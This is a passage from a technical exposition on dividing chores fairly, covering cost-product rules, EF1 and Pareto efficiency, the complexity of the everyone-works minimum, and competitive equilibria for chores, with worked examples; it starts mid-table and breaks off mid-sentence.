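| Ann | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 3 |

There are eight allocations. The table lists four, and swapping Ann with Bob and the dishes with the laundry gives the other four.

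| Ann does | Bob does | Ann's cost | Bob's cost | Cost product | EF1 | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | 0 | 6 | 0 | no | yes |
| dishes | laundry, bathroom | 2 | 5 | **10** | no | no |
| laundry | dishes, bathroom | 1 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| bathroom | dishes, laundry | 3 | 3 | 9 | yes | yes |

Only the second row and its mirror image reach the largest cost product, 10. In the second row, Ann does the dishes and Bob does the laundry, although each minds the other's chore less. If they swapped these two chores, Ann's cost would fall from 2 to 1 and Bob's from 5 to 4. The allocation is not EF1 either. Bob's two chores cost him 5. Without the bathroom, his cost would still be 2, while Ann's chore would cost him only 1.

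Aleksandrov and Walsh published this example with a cost of 4 for the bathroom and concluded that no optimum is EF1 or efficient. With that cost, however, the fourth row has costs of 4 and 3. Its product of 12 ties with the $2\times6$ of the second row, so it is also an optimum, and it is both EF1 and efficient. Lowering the cost to 3 breaks the tie and makes their conclusion hold.

Maximising the product of costs treats bads as if they were goods, so it gives the Nash optimum for two people who want to do as much work as possible. With goods, making one agent better off at nobody's expense raises the product, but with bads it lowers the product, so the rule moves away from such improvements. Aleksandrov's smallest example has two bads, one that only Ann minds and one that only Bob minds. The rule gives each of them the bad they mind, for a product of 1, although swapping the bads would leave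 both with no cost.

The fairness guarantee for goods does not carry over either, because it limits the wrong person's envy. Bob envies Ann in the second row, but if the chores were presents, Ann would envy Bob. EF1 for goods would then require that Bob's bundle without its best item be worth no more to Ann than her own, which holds because $4-3\le2$. EF1 for bads requires that Bob's bundle without its worst item cost Bob no more than Ann's bundle would, which fails because $5-3>1$. Both conditions remove the same chore, but the first uses Ann's numbers and the second uses Bob's.

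### When everyone agrees on the costs

Aleksandrov observed that, with identical valuations, an allocation of bads is EF1 exactly when it would be EF1 for goods with those values, and the same holds for EFX. If Ann and Bob value the items identically, the larger bundle minus an item must be no larger than the smaller bundle in both cases.

Maximising the cost product then gives an EFX allocation, by the same calculation as for goods. If an allocation is not EFX, moving one of the envious agent's bads to the envied agent raises the product. Every allocation is efficient, because the total cost is the same however the agents divide the bads. Finding the optimum is the same problem as for goods, so it is equally hard.

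Maximising the product of costs can also work when agents have different costs, provided the bads are identical. Suppose eight identical night shifts cost Ann 1 each and Bob 10 each. If Ann works $x$ shifts and Bob works $y$, the cost product is $10xy$, which is largest when each works four. Every allocation is efficient, because one person can work less only if the other works more. Aleksandrov and Walsh noted that when the number of identical bads is a multiple of the number of agents, an allocation is EF1 exactly when it maximises the cost product.

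### Minimising the cost product

Minimising the product of costs can leave all the work to one agent, even though each agent prefers a lower cost. The product is zero whenever one agent has no work, so every allocation with an idle agent is a minimum. In the table, Ann can do nothing under this rule while Bob does everything. With more agents, the rule also does not determine how those who work should divide the bads.

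Aleksandrov claimed that minimising the product of costs always gives a Pareto-efficient allocation. This is true for two agents, because one agent does all the work and can do less only if the idle agent does more, but it is false for three. Suppose three agents have the following costs for two bads.

| | Bad 1 | Bad 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 |

If Ann takes bad 2, Bob takes bad 1 and Cara takes nothing, the cost product is $2\times2\times0=0$, the minimum. Ann and Bob could swap bads and each lower their cost to 1, but the product would stay at zero because Cara would still have no bads. Aleksandrov's proof assumes that any improvement would lower the product, which is impossible when the product is already zero. Some minimum is always efficient, such as the one that gives all the bads to one person, but the rule doesn't distinguish it from the other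 minima.

### Making everyone work

Aziz and colleagues considered a fix modelled on the two-stage rule for goods, which first makes as many utilities as possible positive. For bads, the rule would first give work to as many agents as possible, then minimise the product of their costs. If there are enough bads for everyone, this gives the everyone-works minimum, the smallest cost product among allocations in which every agent has at least one bad.

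With two agents and four identical bads, a split of 2 and 2 has a cost product of 4, while a split of 1 and 3 has a product of 3. The rule therefore chooses 1 and 3. This is not EF1, because the agent with three bads would still have two after dropping one, while the other agent has only one.

The imbalance grows with the number of bads. If four people share thirty identical shifts and each must work at least one, minimizing the product of their costs gives three of them one shift each and the fourth twenty-seven, for a product of 27. The even division into 8, 8, 7 and 7 has a product of 3,136. In general, when agents agree on the costs, moving a bad with cost $v$ from an agent with cost $u$ to one with an equal or higher cost $U$ lowers the product by $v(U-u+v)$. At the minimum, no two agents can both have more than one bad, since the one with the lower cost could pass a bad to the other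 and reduce the product. One agent therefore does everything except the $n-1$ lightest bads, which go to the others, one each. If two people share chores with costs 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, their costs are 2 and 14, although the chores could be split evenly into 8 and 8.

The everyone-works minimum can be this lopsided even when everyone does the same amount of work. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Matching Markets with Chores*, studied a setting in which agents can share chores in fractions but each must take on exactly one unit of work. In one of their examples, the first of two chores costs Ann 1 and the second costs her some large number $C$, while Bob's costs are 0 and 1. Minimising the cost product gives Ann the whole second chore, which costs her $C$ times as much as it would cost Bob. The same happens without a zero cost. If $C=10$ and Bob's cost for the first chore is 0.01, this assignment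 has a product of 0.1 and the reverse has a product of 1.

If there are no more bads than agents, on the other hand, nobody gets more than one, so the allocation is EFX.

### Why the everyone-works minimum is efficient

Aleksandrov's claim does hold for the minimum over allocations in which everyone works. Since this minimum excludes allocations that leave somebody idle, the proof has to deal with improvements that lead to them.

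Let $X$ be an everyone-works minimum, and suppose some allocation $Y$ is better for someone and worse for nobody. If everyone works in $Y$, all the costs are positive and none is higher than in $X$, so $Y$ has a smaller product, which is impossible. If $Y$ leaves some agents idle, the following procedure turns it into an allocation in which everyone works.

1. Choose an idle agent. This agent takes back one of the bads they had in $X$ from whoever has it now.
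2. If that leaves the other person with nothing, they take back one of their own bads from $X$ in the same way.
3. Repeat until nobody is idle.

Each step returns a bad to the agent who had it in $X$, and no later step moves it again, so the procedure ends after at most $m$ steps. An agent who takes a bad back had nothing before, so they now have just one bad from their old bundle, and their cost is at most what it was in $X$. Giving up a bad only lowers an agent's cost. The agent who gives one up in the last step still has at least one other, and their cost is now strictly lower than in $X$. In the final allocation, every agent therefore has a bad, no agent has a higher cost than in $X$, and at least one has a lower cost. The product of the costs is then smaller than in $X$, which is again impossible.

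For example, suppose $X$ gives Ann the shopping at a cost of 5, Bob the cooking at a cost of 5 and Cara the ironing at a cost of 1. In $Y$, Ann does the cooking and the ironing at a cost of 1 each, Bob does the shopping at a cost of 1, and Cara does nothing. All three are better off in $Y$, but $Y$ is not an everyone-works allocation. If Cara takes the ironing back from Ann, each person has a cost of 1. The cost product is then 1, compared with 25 in $X$, so $X$ does not minimize the product among everyone-works allocations.

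The proof requires every cost to be positive. If a bad has zero cost for some agent, that agent can receive only that bad, and the product is zero again. Aleksandrov avoids this by first giving each such bad to an agent for whom it has zero cost, then applying the rule to the rest.

### Why no product is enough

For two agents with costs $x$ and $y$,

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

The product of two values rises when their total rises or the gap between them shrinks. For goods, both changes are desirable. For bads, a small gap is still desirable, but so is a small total. Maximising the cost product favours a small gap but a high total, so costs of 2 and 5 beat costs of 3 and 3 in the table, despite the wider gap. Minimising it favours a low total but a wide gap. When everyone agrees on the costs, the total is fixed, so only the gap matters and maximising works.

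Aziz and colleagues suggested maximising the cost product only among Pareto-efficient allocations. In the table, this would give Ann and Bob costs of 3 each.

Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, link the fairness of Nash welfare to its *scale invariance*, which means that multiplying all of one agent's values by a constant does not change the outcome. Maximising or minimising the product of the costs is also scale-invariant. Any continuous score that treats the agents alike, and whose ranking of positive costs does not depend on anyone's units, must depend only on this product.

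Giving up scale invariance does not help. Eckart and colleagues proved that, even for two agents, no rule that minimises an increasing function of the agents' costs guarantees EF1. A smaller version of their argument uses only four bads. Let $C(x,y)$ be the function, where $x$ is Ann's cost and $y$ is Bob's, and suppose it increases whenever both costs do.

Each of the four bads costs Ann 1. The first costs Bob 1, and each of the others costs him 3. An EF1 allocation must give each of them two bads. If Ann had three, her cost after dropping one would be 2, while Bob's bad would cost her only 1. If Bob had three, his cost after dropping one that costs him 3 would be at least 4, while Ann's bad would cost him at most 3. Giving all four to either of them also violates EF1. So in every EF1 allocation, Ann's cost is 2 and Bob's is at least 4, which gives a higher score than $C(1,3)$.

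Bob could also do only the first bad and leave the rest to Ann, for a score of $C(3,1)$. If the rule chooses an EF1 allocation, that allocation's score is at most $C(3,1)$, so $C(1,3)<C(3,1)$. If Ann and Bob swap costs, the same argument gives $C(3,1)<C(1,3)$. These inequalities contradict each other, so the rule must choose an allocation that isn't EF1 on at least one of the two instances.

The full theorem uses more bads to rule out much weaker guarantees. For any fixed numbers k and c, no such rule can ensure that each agent's cost, after removing k bads from their own bundle, is at most c times what the other's bundle would cost them. For goods, the Nash product guarantees EF1 for any number of agents. The theorem does not cover maximising the product of costs, because that score improves as costs rise, but for the same reason this rule can choose inefficient allocations.

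### Measuring each cost against the whole

The argument with four bads works because the function depends only on each agent's cost for the bundle they receive. If Ann does three of the four bads, the function's value is the same whether or not Bob hates those three. Eckart and colleagues therefore divide each agent's cost by that agent's total cost for all the bads, and minimise the sum of the $p$-th powers of these shares, for some fixed number $p$.

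In the instance with four bads, Ann's total disutility for all the bads is 4 and Bob's is 10. If Ann does the three bads that Bob hates, their shares of these totals are 0.75 and 0.1, and the squares add up to about 0.57. If each does two, with Bob taking the first bad and one other, the shares are 0.5 and 0.4, and the squares add up to 0.41. This is the smallest possible sum, and the allocation is EF1.

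Eckart and colleagues proved that for two agents and any $p\ge2$, every allocation that minimises this sum is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. The guarantee fails for $p<2$. For the dishes, the laundry and the bathroom, $p=2$ gives costs of 1 and 4, because $1+16$ is less than $9+9$. With $p=3$, the larger cost counts for more, and the result is 3 and 3, because $27+27$ is less than $1+64$.

With three or more agents, it fails for every $p$ smaller than the number of agents $n$, and their paper leaves open whether some $p\ge n$ always works. Even so, for additive costs and any number of agents, some allocation is both EF1 and Pareto efficient, as Mahara (2025) proved in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*.

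## How hard are the problems for bads?

Maximising the cost product is exactly as hard as maximising Nash welfare for goods, and minimising it without restrictions is trivial. Finding the minimum over allocations in which every agent works is easy when all agents agree on the costs or when there are few agents, but NP-hard when there are many agents with different costs.

### Maximising is the goods problem with the signs changed

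If we replace each bad with a good that is worth as much to each agent as the bad costs them, the product of utilities for every allocation equals the original product of costs. The allocations with the largest cost product are therefore exactly the Nash-optimal allocations of the corresponding goods. Aleksandrov concludes that maximizing the cost product is intractable even for two agents with identical costs.

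Every other result about computing the Nash optimum carries over in the same way. These include the 93% barrier and the 69% guarantee for polynomial-time algorithms, the FPTAS of Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues for a fixed number of agents, and the exact algorithm of Akrami and colleagues for two positive values where one is a whole multiple of the other.

These algorithms are useful for bads mainly when all agents value the bads identically, because a Nash-optimal allocation can otherwise be unfair and wasteful. Aleksandrov and Walsh proved that the greedy algorithm's guarantee of 1.061 also holds for identically valued bads, because the EFX allocations are the same as for the corresponding goods.

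The algorithm of Aleksandrov and Walsh also handles a mixture of goods and bads, as long as everyone assigns the items the same values. It takes the items from largest to smallest absolute value, giving each bad to whoever is best off and each good to whoever is worst off. Suppose Ann and Bob divide goods worth 7, 6 and 5 and bads worth −100, −2 and −1. Ann gets the worst bad and then all three goods, because she remains far behind, and Bob gets the two small bads. Their utilities are −82 and −3, and the allocation is EFX because removing Ann's only bad would end her envy. The factor of 1.061 applies only when all the items are goods or all are bads.

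Aziz and colleagues suggest maximising the cost product only among Pareto-efficient allocations. This restriction does not make the problem easier, because when agents agree on the costs, every allocation is efficient and it rules out none.

### The minimum when everyone agrees on the costs

Without restrictions, giving every bad to one agent solves the problem, so it is interesting only if every agent must get at least one bad. Aleksandrov wrote that this version cannot be solved quickly, but gave no proof. When the agents agree on the costs, the solution is simple. As the previous section explained, one agent gets all but the $n-1$ least costly bads, and the others get one each.

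A swap shows why the others get the lightest ones. Let $U$ be the total cost of the agent with several bads. Suppose one of these bads costs $t$, and another agent's only bad costs $s>t$. Swapping these two bads changes the product of the two agents' costs from $sU$ to $t(U+s-t)$, which lowers it by

$$sU-t(U+s-t)=(s-t)(U-t).$$

This is positive, because $U$ includes at least one other bad.

Suppose three agents share bads whose disutilities are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to each of them, and every agent must take at least one. The minimum product of the agents' total disutilities is $1\times2\times(3+4+5)=24$. The maximum is 125, from the even split into 5, 4+1 and 3+2. In general, sorting the bads is enough to find the minimum, but finding the maximum is strongly NP-hard. Hwang, Onn and Rothblum's *Explicit Solution of Partitioning Problems over a 1-Dimensional Parameter Space* solves a class of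 problems of this kind, in which a set of numbers is divided into groups and the objective depends on the group totals.

The formula also works if the agents' disutilities are proportional. If Ann minds every bad three times as much as Bob does, every allocation's product is three times what it would be if her disutilities matched his, so the same allocations are best. Swapping the two agents' bundles also leaves the product unchanged.

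Costs of 0 and 1 lead to the same formula. The rule first gives each bad that costs some agent 0 to such an agent. The remaining bads cost everyone 1, so all but one of the agents take one each and the last takes the rest. A draft, in which agents take turns to pick a bad, spreads the bads evenly and so maximises the product, although Aleksandrov claims that it finds the minimum.

### A fixed number of agents

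For two agents who disagree, the minimum still takes little more than a sort. Suppose that Ann's total cost at the minimum is $x$ and Bob's is $y$, and that Ann has at least two bads. If she passes Bob a bad that costs her $a$ and him $b$, both still work, so the product cannot fall:

$$\left(1-\frac ax\right)\left(1+\frac by\right)\ge1.$$

Multiplying this out gives $b/y\ge a/x+ab/(xy)$, so $b/y>a/x$ and therefore $a/b<x/y$. Similarly, if Bob has at least two bads, each of them has $a/b>x/y$.

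If both agents have at least two bads, we can therefore sort the bads by the ratio $a/b$ and cut the list at some point. Ann does everything before the cut, and Bob does everything after it. Otherwise, one of them has a single bad, which leaves $2m$ possibilities. An algorithm has to compare only $3m-3$ allocations. For thirty bads, that is 87 out of about a billion.

The cuts alone are not enough. Suppose Ann and Bob have the following costs.

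| | Cleaning | Plants | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Bob | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Ratio | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 |

Cutting the list after the cleaning gives costs of 9 and 10, and cutting it after the plants gives 10 and 9, so the product is 90 either way. If one person only waters the plants and the other does the rest, the product is 19. In other cases a cut is best. Suppose four bads cost Ann 1, 2, 8 and 9 and cost Bob 8, 9, 2 and 1. Cutting the list in the middle gives each of them a cost of 3, for a product of 9, while the best allocation in which somebody does only one bad has a product of 11.

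The same argument works for more agents. Among the agents who have more than one bad at the minimum, each bad must be with the agent for whom its cost is the smallest fraction of that agent's total. The product of these fractions, one for each bad, is smaller than for any other way of sharing the same bads among the same agents.

The denominators in the product are the same for all allocations that give each of these agents the same number of bads as before, so the minimizing allocation must have the smallest product of individual costs among them. Finding such an allocation is a matching problem in which an agent who receives five bads has five places to fill and the weights are the logarithms of the costs.

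An algorithm can therefore try every way to choose which agents do a single bad, which bad each of them does, and how many bads each of the other agents does. It solves one matching problem for each choice and keeps the allocation with the smallest cost product. If the four brothers had thirty chores instead of thirty pieces of furniture, there would be 266,240 choices, compared with about $10^{18}$ allocations. Each matching takes about $30^3$ steps, so a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in about seven seconds. For a fixed number of agents $n$, the number of choices grows like $m^{n-1}$, and the running time is polynomial even if the costs have many digits. For goods, the problem is NP-hard even with two agents if the values can have many digits.

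Geometry explains the difference. Each allocation can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are Ann's cost and Bob's cost. The logarithm is concave, so along any line segment the sum of the logarithms of the two costs is smallest at one of the ends. The minimum therefore lies at a corner of the points' *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, while the maximum can lie anywhere. When Ann and Bob agree on the costs, all the points lie on one line, with the minimum at its ends and the maximum as close as possible to its middle, where there can be far more allocations than near the ends.

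Hwang, Onn and Rothblum prove a general theorem of this kind in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration and Optimization*. They divide objects, each with $k$ numerical attributes, into $p$ groups to maximise a convex function of the groups' totals, and they allow any restriction on group sizes. They show that the hull has polynomially many corners when $k$ and $p$ are fixed, because at a corner a plane separates any two groups, as the cut does for Ann and Bob. An algorithm can then list the corners and compare them.

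The everyone-works minimum has this form. The attributes of a bad are its costs to the $n$ agents, the function is minus the sum of the logarithms of the agents' own costs, and no group may be empty. In a similar example from Hwang and colleagues, the owners of a company split its assets, which each owner values differently, and the aim is to maximise a convex function of the values they receive.

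The algorithm from the general theorem takes about $m^{kp^2}$ steps for $m$ objects. With $k=p=4$ for the four brothers, the exponent is 64, while the number of choices in the matching argument grows as $m^3$. Onn and Rothblum's *Convex Combinatorial Optimization* lowers the exponent to the order of $kp$ when groups can have any size. The edges of the hull then correspond to moving a single object from one group to another, so there are few directions to consider. This version applies to the everyone-works minimum once we guess one bad for each agent, because the other bads can then go to anyone.

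For objectives that are not convex, the running time again depends on the sizes of the numbers. *The Complexity of Vector Partition* (2021) gives an algorithm for any function of the groups' totals, but its running time is polynomial in the values of the attributes, not in their number of digits. The algorithm thus covers Nash welfare for goods in the same way as the table of totals does. Because PARTITION is NP-hard, this dependence on the numbers is unavoidable unless P equals NP.

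A similar result holds when agents can split chores. According to *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores*, a polynomial-time algorithm can list every pattern of who does what in a Pareto-efficient allocation if the number of agents or the number of chores is fixed.

### No more bads than agents

If there are at most as many bads as agents, the rule gives each bad to a different agent. Aleksandrov finds the minimum with the Hungarian method, as for goods, but looks for the matching with the smallest sum of logarithms.

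Zero values complicate this method for goods but not for bads. If an agent has zero disutility for a bad, that agent can take it without being worse off. Every agent has positive disutility for each remaining bad, so every logarithm is defined and any agent can take any of these bads.

Suppose Cara enjoys walking the dog, and two other chores have the following costs.

| | Dishes | Windows |
|---|---|---|
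| Ann | 1 | 4 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 |
| Cara | 3 | 5 |

Cara gets the dog. Of the six ways to give the other two chores to different people, the best gives Ann the dishes and Cara the windows, for a product of 5. Cara does two chores and Bob does none, but only one of Cara's chores is a burden to her.

The bundling method for instances with a few more goods than agents also works for bads if it minimizes the product instead of maximizing it. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of bads exceeds the number of agents by at most a fixed amount. The layered method for a fixed number of item types also works if it excludes empty bundles and keeps the smallest product at each point.

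### Many agents

Finding the everyone-works minimum is NP-hard when the number of agents can grow. The proof reduces from *exact cover by 3-sets*, the problem of deciding, given a list of three-element sets drawn from $3q$ elements, whether $q$ of the sets cover every element exactly once. 3-dimensional matching is a special case of this problem.

The reduction creates one agent for each set, and the following bads.

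| Bad | Number | Cost of 1 to | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bad | one per agent | that agent | $4^q+1$ |
| Element bad | one per element | agents whose set contains the element | $4^q+1$ |

If $q$ disjoint sets cover all the elements, the agent for each of those sets receives its private bad and its three element bads, and so has disutility 4. Every other agent receives only its private bad and has disutility 1. The product of the disutilities is $4^q$.

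No allocation can do better. Every agent has a cost of at least 1, so if anyone does a bad that costs them $4^q+1$, the product is above $4^q$. In any allocation with a product of at most $4^q$, each agent therefore does their own private bad, and each element bad goes to an agent whose set contains the element. An agent who does $x$ element bads has a cost of $1+x$, where $x$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3. This cost is never below $4^{x/3}$:

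| Element bads, $x$ | Cost, $1+x$ | $4^{x/3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers $x$ add up to $3q$, so the product is at least $4^q$, and it equals $4^q$ only if every agent does either none or all three of their element bads. In that case, the sets of the agents who do all three are disjoint and cover every element.

Suppose Ann has the set {1, 2, 3}, Bob has {4, 5, 6} and Cara has {2, 3, 4}. Here $q=2$, so the high cost is 17. Ann and Bob can do all six element bads between them, which gives the minimum product, $4\times4\times1=16$. If Cara does her three elements instead, Ann does one and Bob does two, and the product is $2\times3\times4=24$. If the sets were {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6}, no two would be disjoint, and the minimum would be 24.

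The high cost must be very large. If it were 3 instead of 17, Ann could do her private bad and all six element bads at a total cost of $1+3+9=13$, and the product would be 13. The number $4^q+1$ has only about $0.6q$ digits, so the reduction still takes polynomial time.

The costs in these instances take only two values, one of which is a whole multiple of the other. For goods with such values, an algorithm can find the exact Nash optimum in polynomial time.

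### Approximating the everyone-works minimum

For a minimization problem, an algorithm has approximation factor $\alpha$ if the geometric mean of the agents' costs is always at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible. There seems to be no published approximation algorithm for the everyone-works minimum with many agents, and no published proof of how close an algorithm could get, though known results imply some limits.

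To turn the reduction into a gap reduction, we need instances of exact cover whose "no" cases fail by a wide margin. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) uses such a result. For some constant $\eta>0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of triples with an exact cover from those in which disjoint triples never cover more than a fraction $1-\eta$ of the elements. In the second case, at least $3\eta q$ element bads go to agents who do only one or two of them. The table shows that this raises the product by a factor of at least

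$$\left(\frac{3}{4^{2/3}}\right)^{3\eta q/2}=\left(\frac{3\sqrt3}{4}\right)^{\eta q}\approx1.3^{\eta q},$$

provided that the high cost is raised to $6^q$.

The geometric mean rises by a constant factor only if the number of agents is at most a fixed multiple of $q$. The instances of Hazan, Safra and Schwartz that Akrami and colleagues used for goods worth 4 or 5 have this property. The sets in these instances have four elements instead of three, and in the "yes" cases the disjoint sets cover almost all the elements. The leftover elements can go to agents whose sets contain them, with little effect on the product. The same calculation, with 5 in place of 4, then shows that the everyone-works minimum is APX-hard.

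A simple algorithm does well when the costs are small. It finds the matching of agents to bads with the smallest product $P$, and then gives all the remaining bads to one agent. Every allocation in which everyone works contains such a matching, so its product is at least $P$. If all costs are whole numbers from 1 to $V$, the algorithm's product is at most $P\,(1+(m-n)V)$, which gives an approximation factor of

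$$\bigl(1+(m-n)V\bigr)^{1/n}.$$

For 100 agents and 300 chores with costs from 1 to 10, the approximation factor is about 1.08. One agent still does 201 of the chores, so a good approximation of this objective does little to ensure fairness. If the costs have many digits, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

The same bound limits how many agents can have more than one bad at the exact minimum. An agent with at least two bads has a total cost at least twice that of their cheapest bad. If $r$ agents have more than one bad, the product is at least $2^rP$, so $r$ is at most $\log_2(1+(m-n)V)$. In the example, at most 10 of the 100 agents do more than one chore.

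This leads to an exact algorithm for small costs. It guesses which agents have more than one bad, one bad for each of them, and their total costs. It then replaces the logarithm of each of these agents' costs with its tangent at the guessed total. The objective is now a sum over individual bads, so a matching algorithm can minimise it. The tangent never lies below the logarithm and equals it at the guessed total. When the guess is right, the resulting allocation has a product of costs no larger than the minimum, so it is optimal.

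If the costs are at most a fixed power of $m$, there are $m^{O(\log m)}$ guesses, a quasi-polynomial number. The everyone-works minimum is therefore not strongly NP-hard unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. The Nash optimum for goods, by contrast, is strongly NP-hard even when all agents value the goods identically.

The closest published relative of the many-agent problem is *minimum entropy set cover*, which assigns each element to a set that contains it, so that the elements are concentrated in as few large groups as possible. *Set Covering Problems with General Objective Functions* (2008) shows that this is equivalent to maximising the geometric mean, taken over the elements, of the size of each element's group. Halperin and Karp used the problem in computational biology to infer genetic sequences and proved it NP-complete, according to *Improved approximation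 algorithms for low-density instances of the Minimum Entropy Set Cover* (2012). A greedy algorithm comes within $\log_2 e\approx1.44$ bits of the smallest entropy, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error unless P equals NP. This guarantee is of little help here, because when every set has three elements, the best and worst assignments differ by at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, so an error of 1.44 bits allows almost any assignment.

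### Goods and bads compared

In the table, the middle column applies both to the Nash optimum for goods and to the maximum cost product for bads.

| Case | Nash optimum for goods, or maximum cost product | Everyone-works minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents who agree | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial | Sorting is enough |
| Many agents who agree | Strongly NP-hard; greedy reaches 1.061, and a PTAS exists | Sorting is enough |
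| Fixed number of agents who disagree | NP-hard; an FPTAS exists | Polynomial |
| No more items than agents | One matching if each item can go to a different agent with a non-zero value for it; NP-hard in general | One matching |
| Fixed number of item types, with every copy listed | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Values of 0 and 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two positive values, one a whole multiple of the other | Polynomial | NP-hard |
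| Many agents who disagree | Strongly NP-hard; no factor below 1.076 unless P = NP; best known just under 1.445 | NP-hard and APX-hard; $m^{O(\log m)}$ time for small costs; no constant factor known |

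## Can bads be divided fairly and efficiently without a product to maximise?

An EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation of bads always exists. Mahara's proof of this uses prices instead of a product, an idea that comes from work on divisible items. Divisible items also make it easier to see what happens to the Nash product when bads replace goods.

### Wages for divisible chores

Without their spending limit, the market that Cole and Gkatzelis adapted for goods has a *competitive equilibrium*. Everyone has the same budget and buys the best bundle they can afford, at prices at which everything sells. Nobody envies anyone else, because each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle. The equilibrium is the division with the largest Nash product, which Eisenberg and Gale's convex program finds by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities. This sum is strictly concave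 in the utilities, so there is only one best set of utilities.

For bads, agents earn money instead of spending it. Each chore has a wage, and everyone must earn the same amount, say one dollar. Each agent chooses the least unpleasant way to earn it, and at equilibrium wages all the chores get done. There is still no envy, because anyone could have earned their dollar by doing another agent's bundle.

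Unlike goods, bads can have several equilibria. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two agents share two chores and each minds a different chore more. Suppose Ann's disutility is 1 for cooking and 3 for cleaning, and Bob's is the reverse. There are then three equilibria.

| Ann does | Bob does | Wage for cooking | Wage for cleaning | Ann's cost | Bob's cost | Cost product |
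|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all the cooking | all the cleaning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all the cooking, 1/3 of the cleaning | 2/3 of the cleaning | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 2/3 of the cooking | 1/3 of the cooking, all the cleaning | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 |

In the second row, cleaning pays three times as much as cooking. Ann minds it three times as much, so she is willing to do either. She earns half a dollar from the cooking and another half dollar from a third of the cleaning. Bob earns his dollar from the rest of the cleaning. All three divisions are efficient and envy-free, but most people would prefer the first. If each agent minded their more disliked chore a hundred times as much as the other, instead of three times, Ann's cost in the second row would be 50.5.

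Efficient divisions run from Bob doing everything, with costs of 0 and 4, through costs of 1 and 1, to Ann doing everything. Along this path the cost product rises from 0 to 4/3, falls to 1, rises to 4/3 again and falls back to 0. The three equilibria are the two peaks and the valley between them. Bogomolnaia, Moulin, Sandomirskiy and Yanovskaya proved in 2017 that, in general, the equilibria are the *critical points* of the cost product on the efficient frontier.

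The reason is short. Let $c_i$ be agent $i$'s cost at an equilibrium. Agent $i$ earns one dollar at a cost of $c_i$, so the best wage available to $i$ is $1/c_i$ per unit of cost. A chore that costs $d_{ij}$ therefore pays at most $d_{ij}/c_i$, and exactly that if $i$ does any of it. Now take any other division of the same chores, with costs $y_i$. Its workers would earn at most $y_i/c_i$ each, and the total wages are still $n$ dollars, so

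$$\sum_i \frac{y_i}{c_i}\ \ge\ n.$$

Conversely, if the agents can achieve positive costs $c_i$ for which every division satisfies this inequality, then paying $\min_i d_{ij}/c_i$ for each chore $j$ gives an equilibrium. The inequality is the first-order condition for a minimum of $\sum_i\ln c_i$, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small change from the costs $c_i$ lowers the sum.

With goods, the inequality is reversed and is the first-order condition for a maximum. A concave function has only one maximum, so the condition identifies it. But a concave function can satisfy the first-order condition for a minimum at many points. Its true minimum is no use here because it leaves some agent idle and earning nothing.

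The number of equilibria can therefore grow exponentially with the number of people. Suppose twenty people form ten pairs like Ann and Bob, and each person minds the other pairs' chores a hundred times as much as the easier of their own pair's chores. Each pair can settle on any of its three equilibria independently of the others, so there are at least $3^{10}=59{,}049$ equilibria.

Aziz and colleagues suggested maximising the product of costs among efficient allocations. If Ann and Bob can split their chores, this rule selects one of the product's two peaks, where one person has three times the other's cost, although both could have a cost of 1.

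### How hard is an equilibrium to find?

Chaudhury and colleagues first asked whether an algorithm can avoid the worst equilibria. They looked for an equilibrium in which nobody does a chore whose disutility to them reaches a set threshold. Such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose Ann may do only an easy chore, while Bob may do the easy one with disutility 1 or a hard one with disutility 2. Ann earns half of the total pay from the easy chore, so it pays at least as much as the hard one. Bob then prefers the easy chore, and nobody does the hard one.

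They proved that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is strongly NP-hard, even when everyone must earn the same amount. It stays hard if the equilibrium only has to get each chore done approximately, up to a factor just above 11/12. The reduction is from 3-SAT and uses pairs of agents with exactly two equilibria. If Bob may not cook in the first example, only the first two rows of the table remain.

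Their second result concerns agents who each bring some of the chores and must earn enough to pay for having those done. An equilibrium always exists under two conditions:

- Any two agents have either exactly the same permitted chores or none in common, so the agents fall into groups.
- The groups form a connected network of trade. There is a link from one group to another if, for each of the second group's chores, some member of the first group brings some of it, and it must be possible to get from any group to any other by following links.

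Even then, finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and its best-known hard problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

Neither result covers the basic problem, in which each agent has a fixed amount to earn and may do any chore. In November 2026, Kroer, Mehta and Nan, in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*, and Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*, independently settled its complexity by proving that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as any problem in *CLS*. This is the class of search problems in PPAD that can also be solved by local search, which makes one small improvement after another and may take a very long time. Liu and colleagues note that several cryptographic assumptions imply that CLS contains problems with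 no polynomial-time algorithm.

Both proofs start from the problem of finding a point where no small change improves a given quadratic function, when each variable lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues create a chore for each variable $x_j$ and make its wage proportional to $1+tx_j$, where $t$ is tiny. Equilibrium wages are critical points of a sum of logarithms, and

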